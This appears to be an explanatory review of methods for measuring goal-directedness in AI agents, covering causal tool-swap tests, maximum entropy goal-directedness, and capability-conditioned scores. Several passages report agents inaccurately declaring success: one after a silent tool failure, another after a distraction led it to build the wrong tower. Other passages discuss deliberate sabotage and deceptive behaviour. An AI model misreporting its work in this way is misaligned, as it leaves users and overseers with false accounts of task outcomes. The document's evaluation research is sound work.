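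| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the changes will behave as the last column shows. The final row is especially informative because a mouse that reversed direction whenever anything changed would get it wrong.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that does not require the experimenter to know in advance which variable is the decision or what the goal is:

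1. Hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of them and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeating this for every pair shows, among other things, that the decision rule responds to both p and q.
2. Find out which variables matter for their own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese.
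3. Disconnect the choice from its consequences. A decision rule should then stop responding, because nothing the mouse does makes any difference.
4. Label the variable that passed this last check a decision, and the variable it responds to for its own sake a utility, which is the authors' term for what the agent is trying to obtain.

The procedure provably identifies agents correctly under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change. Real systems do not, so a system that fails to adapt may have the goal but lack the skill to pursue it under the new conditions.

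Under the causal definition, the giant lookup table that copies AlphaGo move for move is not an agent on its own, because it would keep giving the same answers if the rules of Go changed. AlphaGo's policy network is not an agent on its own either once training has ended. Kenton and colleagues consider most trained policies to be non-agents by themselves, and regard the policy together with its training process as the agent, since training under different rules would have produced different play.

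### Changing what a tool does

An evaluator can apply the same idea to a language model agent by changing what its tools do. Suppose the agent has to save a report so that a colleague can open it tomorrow. It has two tools with meaningless names, tool_1 and tool_2, and can list the contents of a shared folder. In the first version of the environment, tool_1 saves the report to the folder and tool_2 deletes it. The second version swaps these effects. An agent that is trying to save the report should switch to tool_2, while one following a habit will keep calling tool_1.

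Language models choose their actions partly at random, so a single run of each version proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a way to intervene on an agent's recorded run by forcing an action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or substituting another model. As a baseline, it resamples a decision with nothing changed to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. Suppose the agent's final choice is tool_1 in 94 of 100 runs of the original version, in 91 of another 100 runs of the same version, and in 12 of 100 after the swap. The drop of about 80 percentage points is far larger than the 3-point difference between the two sets of unchanged runs.

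Two further conditions would show which goal the agent's adaptation serves. In the first, the colleague receives a copy of the report whatever the agent does. If the agent still switches tools to keep the file in the folder, its goal may be to keep the file there rather than to give the colleague access. In the second, the task is to delete the report, so the same swap should change the agent's choices in the opposite direction. If the agent chooses tool_2 after the swap under both instructions, it is responding to the change without regard to the goal.

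### Told, discovering or retrained

The mouse can adapt only if it knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when it chooses its policy from later changes that it cannot respond to. For a mouse, the first kind might last for many trials and the second for only one. A language model can learn of a change from a message, from the results of its own actions or through further training, and an evaluation tests something different in each case.

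Telling the model about the tool is easiest, but the message may change more than the model's knowledge of the tool. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's intentions by stating that an outcome was already certain and checking whether its reply changed. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer partly to get the user to seek help. When GPT-4 was prompted to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said it, but carried on when the user said "apple".

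In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two alternatives to the naive explanation that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user. The extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later built benchmarks from the same procedure, and their results could be misread in the same way. In the tool test, a model might also treat a notice that the tools have been swapped as an instruction to use the other one. The version in which the agent has to delete the report guards against that.

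A model may also fail to use information it has been given. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail tool and then changed a detail of the tool. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the new definition but still used the old field name. The calendar accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent reported success. With full documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 26 to 49 per cent of the time, and announcing the update barely helped them.

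Xu and colleagues found that at most 6 per cent of experienced runs consulted the documentation before making a change, so it is more likely that these models never noticed the difference than that they stopped being agents after completing one task. Evaluators should therefore record whether a model notices a difference separately from whether it adapts. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) does this in 1,920 trials with faulty tools, recording whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether its next action was different and whether it reached the right final state. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults and took more action than matched models without extended reasoning, but recovered no better overall.

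Letting the agent discover the change avoids hints, but requires it to explore. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave models tools with random names, then reassigned some of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 of its five-task episodes both with and without the reassignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 45 per cent without it and none with it. Many agents tried one tool after another when they could have deduced the new arrangement from what they already knew. This is inefficient, but still counts as adaptation under the causal definition. When Toh and colleagues also added random failures and time limits, even Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes, but that result reflects the difficulty of the test more than the model's goals.

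An evaluator also cannot expect an agent to respond to a change until the agent has seen enough evidence of it. In *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026), a model had to predict how actions would alter a database. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.05 with no examples of the action, 0.40 with one and 0.70 with four. The harness also affects how well an agent responds. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent system that tests and revises its own rules about the environment. The system had to open a locked door, and halfway through 40 episodes a different key began to work, without warning. It solved 69.6 per cent of episodes in new versions of the test, while a system with a fixed world model solved 1.3 per cent. Some of the tasks also had hidden requirements, so the changed key does not explain the whole gap.

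Retraining tests the training process and the model together. If a model switches tools only after thousands of new training examples, this shows that its training can find the right tool, which may be true even if the finished model never adapts to anything. Failure after retraining is also ambiguous, because training can't reward the use of a tool that the model never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used text puzzles in which the usual tool for an obstacle stopped working and another one worked instead. Whether reinforcement learning, or training by reward, taught the model to use the new tool depended on how often the original model would have tried it and succeeded.

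The type of earlier training also affects how a model responds without retraining. According to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), models trained to imitate examples tended to call an old tool after a new one had replaced it in the prompt, while models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new tool. For most purposes, discovery is the best of the three conditions because retraining doesn't affect the result and the agent has no instruction to follow. The told condition is also worth running, because an agent that adapts only when told probably has trouble noticing changes, while one that adapts in neither condition may lack the skill or the goal.

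### A thermostat, a Go program and a chat model

| | Intentional stance | Agents and Devices | Discovering Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Behaviour and the system's situation | A trajectory, candidate goals and device rules | Experiments that change what actions do |
| Verdict | Graded, but informal | A probability | Yes or no |
| Thermostat | A minimal case | Close to even | Not alone, but yes with its designers |
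| Go program | Yes | Yes, even without search | Usually only with its training process |
| Chat model | Yes, where a goal predicts its replies | Depends on the goals and rules compared | Yes, for outcomes it adapts to secure |
| Role of breadth | Makes beliefs and desires more specific | None | Enters through the range of changes tested |

The definitions differ most clearly on the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues place it on the borderline because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues do not call it an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent under their definition, because the designers would have built it differently had they known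 about the rewiring.

Chat models fit the causal definition better than most trained game players because, although their weights are also fixed after training, they can learn from the conversation. Ward and colleagues therefore argue that GPT-4 approximates a system that adapts robustly. However, GPT-4's goal of making the user say "banana" came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that the objective must belong to the system itself, and concludes that no existing experiment on deceptive behaviour has shown this. That standard is important for claims about a model's own goals, but it is stricter than necessary for measuring how well an agent pursues a task it has been given.

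Breadth plays the largest part in Dennett's account. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. As it becomes more versatile, fewer other interpretations fit, and its beliefs and desires become more definite. An evaluator who adopted this notion of agency would build some breadth into the measure of goals from the start.

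The other two definitions mostly avoid this problem, since a triangle with four possible targets or a mouse with one choice can qualify as an agent. But the causal test can also end up measuring breadth if the evaluator changes too many things, because adapting to swapped tools, a new programming language and a new set of laws requires several kinds of competence. To separate goal-directedness from breadth, the evaluator should use small changes that the agent can handle when asked directly.

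### Agency and the observer's frame

The thermostat's status as an agent changed when its designers were included in the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. On their account, an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a prior choice to judge whether a system meets each of these four conditions.

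When a person uses a stick, whether the stick is part of the agent depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, unless the observer has a principle for excluding empty goals. A fixed policy adapts if adapting means giving different outputs for different inputs, but not if it means changing the mapping from inputs to outputs.

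The source of an action depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues illustrate with an example from their own procedure. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how someone builds a thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. Omitting only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while omitting only correctness makes it the utility. None of these descriptions is unreasonable, since someone made choices about both the blueprint and the thermometer.

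Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to future work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong for practical purposes, since they also suggest that observers could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. This suggestion is close to Dennett's position that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it succeeds. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can still measure it once they agree on a frame.

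Evaluators should fix the frame before running the test. For the report-saving agent, the boundary could include the model and its harness but exclude the training process. The variables would be the tool calls, the contents of the folder and whether the colleague can open the report. The candidate goals would be the assigned outcome and a few rivals the evaluator wrote down beforehand, and adaptation would mean changing tools after seeing evidence of the swap. A second evaluator who included the training process could reach a different verdict on the same model without either evaluator being mistaken.

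## Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

After fixing the frame and writing down candidate goals, an evaluator scores how well each goal accounts for what the agent does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based such a score on Dennett's intentional stance and called it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent scores highly for a goal if its actions are much easier to predict by assuming it pursues that goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

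MEG is an average over runs of a task, unlike the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculated, so recording more runs makes the MEG estimate more precise but doesn't push it up.

### How the score works

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and then moves one way. The calculation has four steps:

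1. Choose the decision and the outcome. Here the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese.
2. Posit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
3. For each average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. Use each of these policies to predict what the mouse does, keep the one that predicts best, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

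The third step uses the most random policies because anything less random would include an extra assumption, such as a liking for left turns, that the goal does not explain. It covers every attainable level of utility so that an agent can count as goal-directed without being perfect. In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

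Here Π<sub>U</sub> is the set of policies from the third step, and π′ is one of them. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information the decision depends on, and |D| is the number of options. The expectation is an average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The table uses natural logarithms to show how well four of the candidate policies predict its behaviour.

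| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average utility of that policy | Average log probability of the mouse's choices | Gain over a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.05 |

The best prediction is 0.8, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. More confident predictions score lower because they give very low probabilities to the mouse's wrong turns. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best candidate predicts every move with certainty, so the average log probability is 0 and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

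For a single decision like this one, each candidate policy chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The larger β is, the more strongly the policy favours better options. The 0.8 policy has β = log 2, which gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the empty side ½, so the policy chooses the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

In tasks with many steps, an algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the policy for a given β. It then compares that policy's average utility with the agent's, raising β if the agent's is higher and lowering it if the agent's is lower. For a known utility function, this search cannot get stuck at a suboptimal β. But the evaluator has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, because a log of the agent's behaviour doesn't show how much utility those policies would have achieved.

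### Effort and ability

MEG doesn't separate effort from ability, so the score of 0.19 doesn't show why the mouse misses the cheese one time in five. One mouse might see perfectly but try for the cheese only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise pick a side at random, which gives it a success rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Another might try every time but see so poorly that it mistakes the cheese's position on one trial in five. Both mice reach the cheese with probability 0.8, so both score 0.19.

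A partial remedy would be to record what the short-sighted mouse saw and predict its turns from that instead of from the cheese's true position. The mouse would then score 0.69, because it always goes where it thinks the cheese is. This works for errors of perception that leave a record, but not for a language model agent that reads an error message correctly and then reasons badly about it, because the evaluator has no comparable variable to condition on.

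Occasional random actions can greatly reduce an agent's MEG score. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent walks from one top corner to the other while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The optimal policy scored 37.8. A policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise took the best action scored 2.4, and one that acted at random 50 per cent of the time scored 0.20. This is probably because MEG's candidate policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues instead compare an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow, as the next section explains.

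### Tests of different sizes

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |D| over all the decisions, so the maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one. In the table below, the agent picks the single right option 80 per cent of the time, all wrong options are equally bad, and the decisions are independent and equally important.

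| Test | Maximum score | Score of the 80 per cent agent | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decision, 2 options | 0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 10 decisions, 2 options each | 6.93 | 1.93 | 28% |
| 10 decisions, 4 options each | 13.86 | 6.66 | 48% |

An agent that errs on a fifth of its decisions scores 1.93 on the second test, nearly three times the perfect mouse's score on the first. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance, and a longer test provides more evidence. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means raw scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

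Dividing by the maximum removes the effect of the number of decisions in this example, but an agent reaches the maximum only if exactly one policy is best. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to three while keeping the grid and actions the same. Optimal policies scored 37.8 with the narrower goal and 16.8 with the wider one, because many more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG is therefore safest to use for comparing different agents on the same test.

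### Rescaled, unreachable and reversed goals

MEG does not depend on the units of utility. The mouse's score is the same whether the cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1, or 100 and 0. More generally, replacing U with aU + b changes nothing as long as a is not zero. Simpler methods lack this property. For example, if an evaluator fixed β at 1 and doubled every utility, the perfect mouse's average log probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, and it would look more goal-directed although its behaviour and preferences were the same. MEG avoids this because it does not fix β, and halving β cancels the doubling.

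An agent also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Suppose the candidate goal is rain tomorrow. Every policy the mouse could follow has the same average utility, so the most random policy at that level is the uniform one. The uniform policy is also the baseline for predicting the mouse's actions, so there is no improvement over the baseline to score. The score is zero even if the mouse always turns left before a rainy day.

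The number a in the invariance result can be negative, so a goal and its opposite always get the same score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching it, the same as a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, and consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that anyone who prefers a signed score can make it negative whenever the agent does worse than random. Evaluators should at least report whether the agent acted towards the goal or against it, because otherwise an agent that deliberately sabotages a task could get the same score as one that completes it.

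### When the goal is unknown

Sometimes an evaluator suspects that a system is steering an outcome but does not know which way. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that may be trying to influence its users' preferences. In such cases the evaluator tries a whole class 𝒰 of utility functions and keeps the highest score:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

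The class of candidate goals can contain every utility function over a chosen outcome. In the mouse example, there are effectively only three, which assign more utility to getting cheese, more to not getting it, or the same to both. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, but the search may miss the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score. In CliffWorld with a one-square goal, the search found a score of about 34, below the 37.8 that the true reward gives.

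If an evaluator chooses the agent's own actions as the outcome, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even that of Shah's twitching robot. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. For a language model agent, the outcome should be something in its environment, such as the contents of a folder.

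The outcome may also have to include the instruction. Suppose an agent is told to save a file half the time and told to delete it the other half, and it always obeys. If the outcome is only whether the file exists, no single preference predicts the agent's choices and it scores zero. If the outcome also includes the instruction, "do what the instruction says" predicts every choice and the score is 0.69. An evaluator who left out the instruction would conclude that an obedient agent had no goal.

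Even a well-chosen outcome may be only a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. An evaluator interested in next week's results can therefore look for evidence in tomorrow's. But for the same reason, MEG cannot show which of the two is the agent's goal. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can show this by cutting the link between the two outcomes.

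MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and tested no language models. They warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. Identifying an unknown goal is even harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the strong assumptions under which behaviour can in principle reveal a goal, including that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly to new environments, and describes them as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

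### Xu and Rivera's alternative

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a definition that needs no particular candidate goal. They call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, meaning functions that give a significant reward in only a few states or transitions. They use sparsity as a form of simplicity, to exclude convoluted goals constructed to fit the behaviour. Sparse rewards also favour agents that plan several steps ahead.

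The score is a ratio. An evaluator imagines two ways of generating policies, one that picks a random sparse reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and another that picks each action at random. The score is how much more likely the first method is to produce the policy in question:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{near-optimal for a random sparse reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}$$

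Nobody can list all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the first method, the policy's score is p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and 0.8 gives 4. They also compare sparse rewards with rewards spread over every state, to measure sparsity alone.

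This method worked fairly well in small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach next. Policies that kept moving and could reach more states next got higher scores, as earlier theory about optimal policies had predicted. But the features Xu and Rivera used could not reliably separate sparse from dense rewards, and in worlds with less structure the optimal policies were spread so evenly that they were hard to tell from random ones.

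The results were inconclusive in a larger simulation of a taxi collecting passengers. Xu and Rivera expected policies that used look-ahead search to score higher than ordinary trained ones, but the two scored about the same. When they randomly replaced some of the trained policies' actions that kept the taxi in place with moves, the scores rose. These random changes are unlikely to make a taxi pursue its goal more strongly, so the classifier was probably responding partly to movement.

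They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. They trained some copies on every word fragment of worked mathematics problems and others on only one or ten random fragments per problem, which is roughly equivalent to dense and sparse rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could rank them correctly by how sparse their training was, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that one copy pursues goals more strongly than another.

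The definition has another drawback when separating goal-directedness from breadth. Xu and Rivera want a goal-directed policy to do well under many reward functions because this suggests that it could generalise across tasks. A program that relentlessly pursued one unusual objective might be near-optimal for very few reward functions, and would then get a low score. MEG can give such a program a high score, provided the evaluator thinks of the right objective.

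### The missing cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both approaches. In their first objection to MEG, they imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so even wandering at random is optimal, and the definition seems to make every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. They give two variations, one replacing the mouse with a stone that cannot move and the other replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

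MEG's results contradict the claim that it is too permissive. The mouse in the empty grid scores zero because it cannot affect the outcome. The stone has only one option, so its maximum score is log 1, which is also zero. Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole case depends on how one formalises "affecting" the outcome, since the mouse's moves do lead to different states. But if all those states have the same utility, every policy gets the same utility, so the uniform policy is again the only candidate and the score is zero.

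In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no goal, only that all behaviours score equally. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse may strongly want cheese even when the grid has none, so the test grid should contain some. An evaluator should treat a zero as a finding about the agent only if the test gave the agent a real chance to affect the outcome.

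### Goals of different granularity

A more difficult objection is that the same behaviour may fit several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached.

MEG can distinguish them if the test includes situations where the best action differs between them. For example, half the trials could use cheddar and half gouda.

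| The mouse's behaviour | Score for "any cheese" | Score for "cheddar only" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to either cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Goes to cheddar 80% of the time, and to gouda 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The broader goal predicts the first mouse's behaviour better, and the narrower goal predicts the second's better. If every trial had used cheddar, the two goals would have had the same score as each other for each mouse.

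However, the objection applies when the test lacks such situations, as in CliffWorld. With a goal region of four squares, an optimal policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for, but about 35 for the best utility function the search found. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that valued only those squares explained its behaviour better. An evaluator who trusted the higher score would have named the wrong goal. Removing the nearest squares would expose the mistake, but MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets, and MacDermott and colleagues leave its extension to altered environments for future work.

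No finite test can rule out every refinement of a candidate goal, such as wanting cheese only until next year. This limit on what an evaluator can claim applies to any generalisation from observed cases. In practice, the evaluator only needs to distinguish between the few goal descriptions that would matter for how people use the agent.

### Several agents at once

In their third objection, Rajcic and Søgaard place two mice in the grid, each watching the other. If the mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and a mouse that sees its rival walk away has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG uses causal diagrams without loops, but this mutual dependence is a loop. Game theory can handle it, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

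None of MEG's results resolves this. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the second mouse's strategy and treating that mouse as part of the environment. MEG then applies, but the resulting score holds only for that opponent and does not measure how the two mice would adapt to each other.

More recent work suggests that the loop is not a fundamental obstacle. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use models in which the events of a single round still run in one direction, and the loops connect only the players' decision rules. They count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent successfully predicts its behaviour. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent.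 The error was 95.0 per cent smaller than when assuming no change if the voting system chose what was best for the citizens overall, and 88.6 per cent smaller if it used the median vote, but 9.3 per cent larger if a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone.

This extends the predictive approach to groups, but it doesn't give each member a MEG score. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to teams of language model agents but have not done so. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about computation also still applies, since finding the strategies that a large group will settle on can require a great deal of it.

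### Whether an objective measure exists

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that a score describes only how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They extend the argument to methods that examine a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a reason to distrust raw weights as a guide to goals, but it is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's language model test, which used the models' activity while they processed text.

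The conclusion is right if "objective" means independent of every choice the evaluator makes. MEG depends on the decisions, outcomes and utility functions the evaluator selects, and these are part of the frame that Abel and colleagues describe. But two evaluators who agree on the mouse, the cheese and the utility function will both get 0.19, even if one of them hoped for 0.69.

Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such measures are not fundamentally misguided and may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in appropriate settings. They propose placing agents in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without first attributing goals to them. This would help researchers study interacting agents and would reveal behaviour that a short test misses. But an observer still needs a candidate goal to decide what an agent is persisting in, and therefore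 whether a change of course counts as a lapse.

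## Correcting the score for what the model is able to do

MEG cannot distinguish a sharp-sighted mouse that only sometimes tries for the cheese from a short-sighted one that always tries, if the two reach it equally often. Everitt and colleagues separate such cases by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is 1 if the agent does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance.

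### Actual and attainable performance

The score divides the agent's actual improvement over chance by the improvement its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{attainable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each R is an average return. R<sub>actual</sub> is the agent's return, R<sub>random</sub> is the return from picking every action at random, and R<sub>attainable</sub> is the highest return any policy could get with the agent's level of ability.

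Suppose two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and a random pair averages 15 cm. Separate tests show that model A measures blocks accurately enough to reach 18 cm, while model B measures accurately enough to reach only 16.5 cm.

| Model | Random tower | Attainable tower | Tower it builds | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 cm | 18 cm | 17.4 cm | 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 |
| B | 15 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 |

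An ordinary benchmark would rank A first because its tower is taller, but B gets the higher GD because it does everything it is able to do. A developer could add 0.6 cm to A's tower by getting A to apply skills it already has, but would have to teach B to measure better before it could build a taller one.

The two mice also get different scores. A mouse moving at random reaches the cheese half the time, and both mice reach it 80 per cent of the time. The sharp-sighted mouse could reach it every time, so its GD is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The short-sighted mouse could reach it at most 80 per cent of the time, so its GD is 1.

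Unlike MEG, GD distinguishes pursuing a goal from working against it. A builder with A's abilities that deliberately chose the shortest blocks and built a 12 cm stack would score −1. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's abilities.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle their stone that cannot move, because the best attainable behaviour accounts for the stone's limits. The stone's attainable return equals its random return, so its GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That is reasonable, since the task provides no evidence either way.

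A small denominator causes more trouble in practice than a zero one. If the evaluator underestimated both attainable tower heights by 0.5 cm, A's score would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 and B's from 1 to 1.5. The score of B, the weaker model, is less reliable because its attainable performance is closer to random. Evaluators should therefore choose tasks on which even the weakest model could do much better than chance.

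### Simulating the attainable result

An evaluator can record the tower a model builds but has to estimate what tower it was able to build. To make this estimate, Everitt and colleagues split the task into subtasks, test the model on each one alone, and simulate the result if the model did every subtask as well within the full task as it did alone.

The tests use a text-based world of blocks. The model reasons in writing and then gives one action, such as measuring block a or stacking a on b, and the environment returns the result. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The model is told in its instructions that measurements are noisy, that repeating them helps and that it can take as many as it likes.

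For the task of building the tallest two-block tower, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the whole task repeatedly and record the block heights and the finished towers.
2. In separate runs, ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
3. Take the blocks from one of the whole-task runs and add a randomly chosen error from step 2 to each true height.
4. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest and record their true combined height. Also record the height of a random pair.
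5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times and put the averages into the formula.

Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 cm high and the simulation draws errors of −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4 cm. The blocks then appear to be 8.5, 8.7 and 8.6 cm high, so the simulated builder picks the last two. Their true heights add up to 16.8 cm, although the best pair would have given 17.6 cm. The expected score therefore allows for the kinds of error the model made in the subtask, and the model is not penalised for them.

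A model loses points if it measures less carefully in the larger task than in the subtask. With one reading per block, an 8 cm block will look taller than a 9 cm block about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent with five readings per block. A model that takes five readings when estimating a height but only one when building a tower will usually fall short of its simulated result.

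### The four block-building tasks

Everitt and colleagues built four larger tasks from five subtasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, name the best way to divide the blocks into two towers | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
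| Plan and Execute | Work out the best arrangement and build it | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, work out the best arrangement and build it | All five |

In the last three tasks, the best arrangement is the one whose shorter tower is as high as possible. There are 3 ways to divide three blocks into two towers, 7 for four blocks and 15 for five. To simulate the result a model could attain, Everitt and colleagues first count the arrangements the model can list when asked repeatedly for another. The simulation draws that many at random, adds the model's typical calculation errors and picks the one that looks best. It then moves blocks between towers to reproduce the mistakes the model makes when selecting and building.

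The two tasks that combine planning with building also include disturbances. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has the same chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Everitt and colleagues added these disturbances because psychologists consider resistance to distraction a sign of goal-directed behaviour in people.

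In one published run of Plan and Execute, the blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm high, and the agent correctly decided to leave the first on its own and stack the other two. After a disturbance made it pick up the wrong block, it put that block back and picked up the right one, but then stacked the first block on the third. When the environment sent it part of an encyclopedia article about language models, the agent praised the explanation and declared its task complete. The shorter tower was 5.10 cm high instead of the 8.86 cm its plan would have given.

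The published transcript of the building subtask has the same two 20 per cent settings. This makes the comparison between the subtask and the larger task fairer, but GD then counts distractibility as a limit on ability. If distractions spoiled a model's work equally often in both tasks, the model could still score 1. To measure resistance to distraction, an evaluator would have to test building ability without disturbances and add them only to the larger task.

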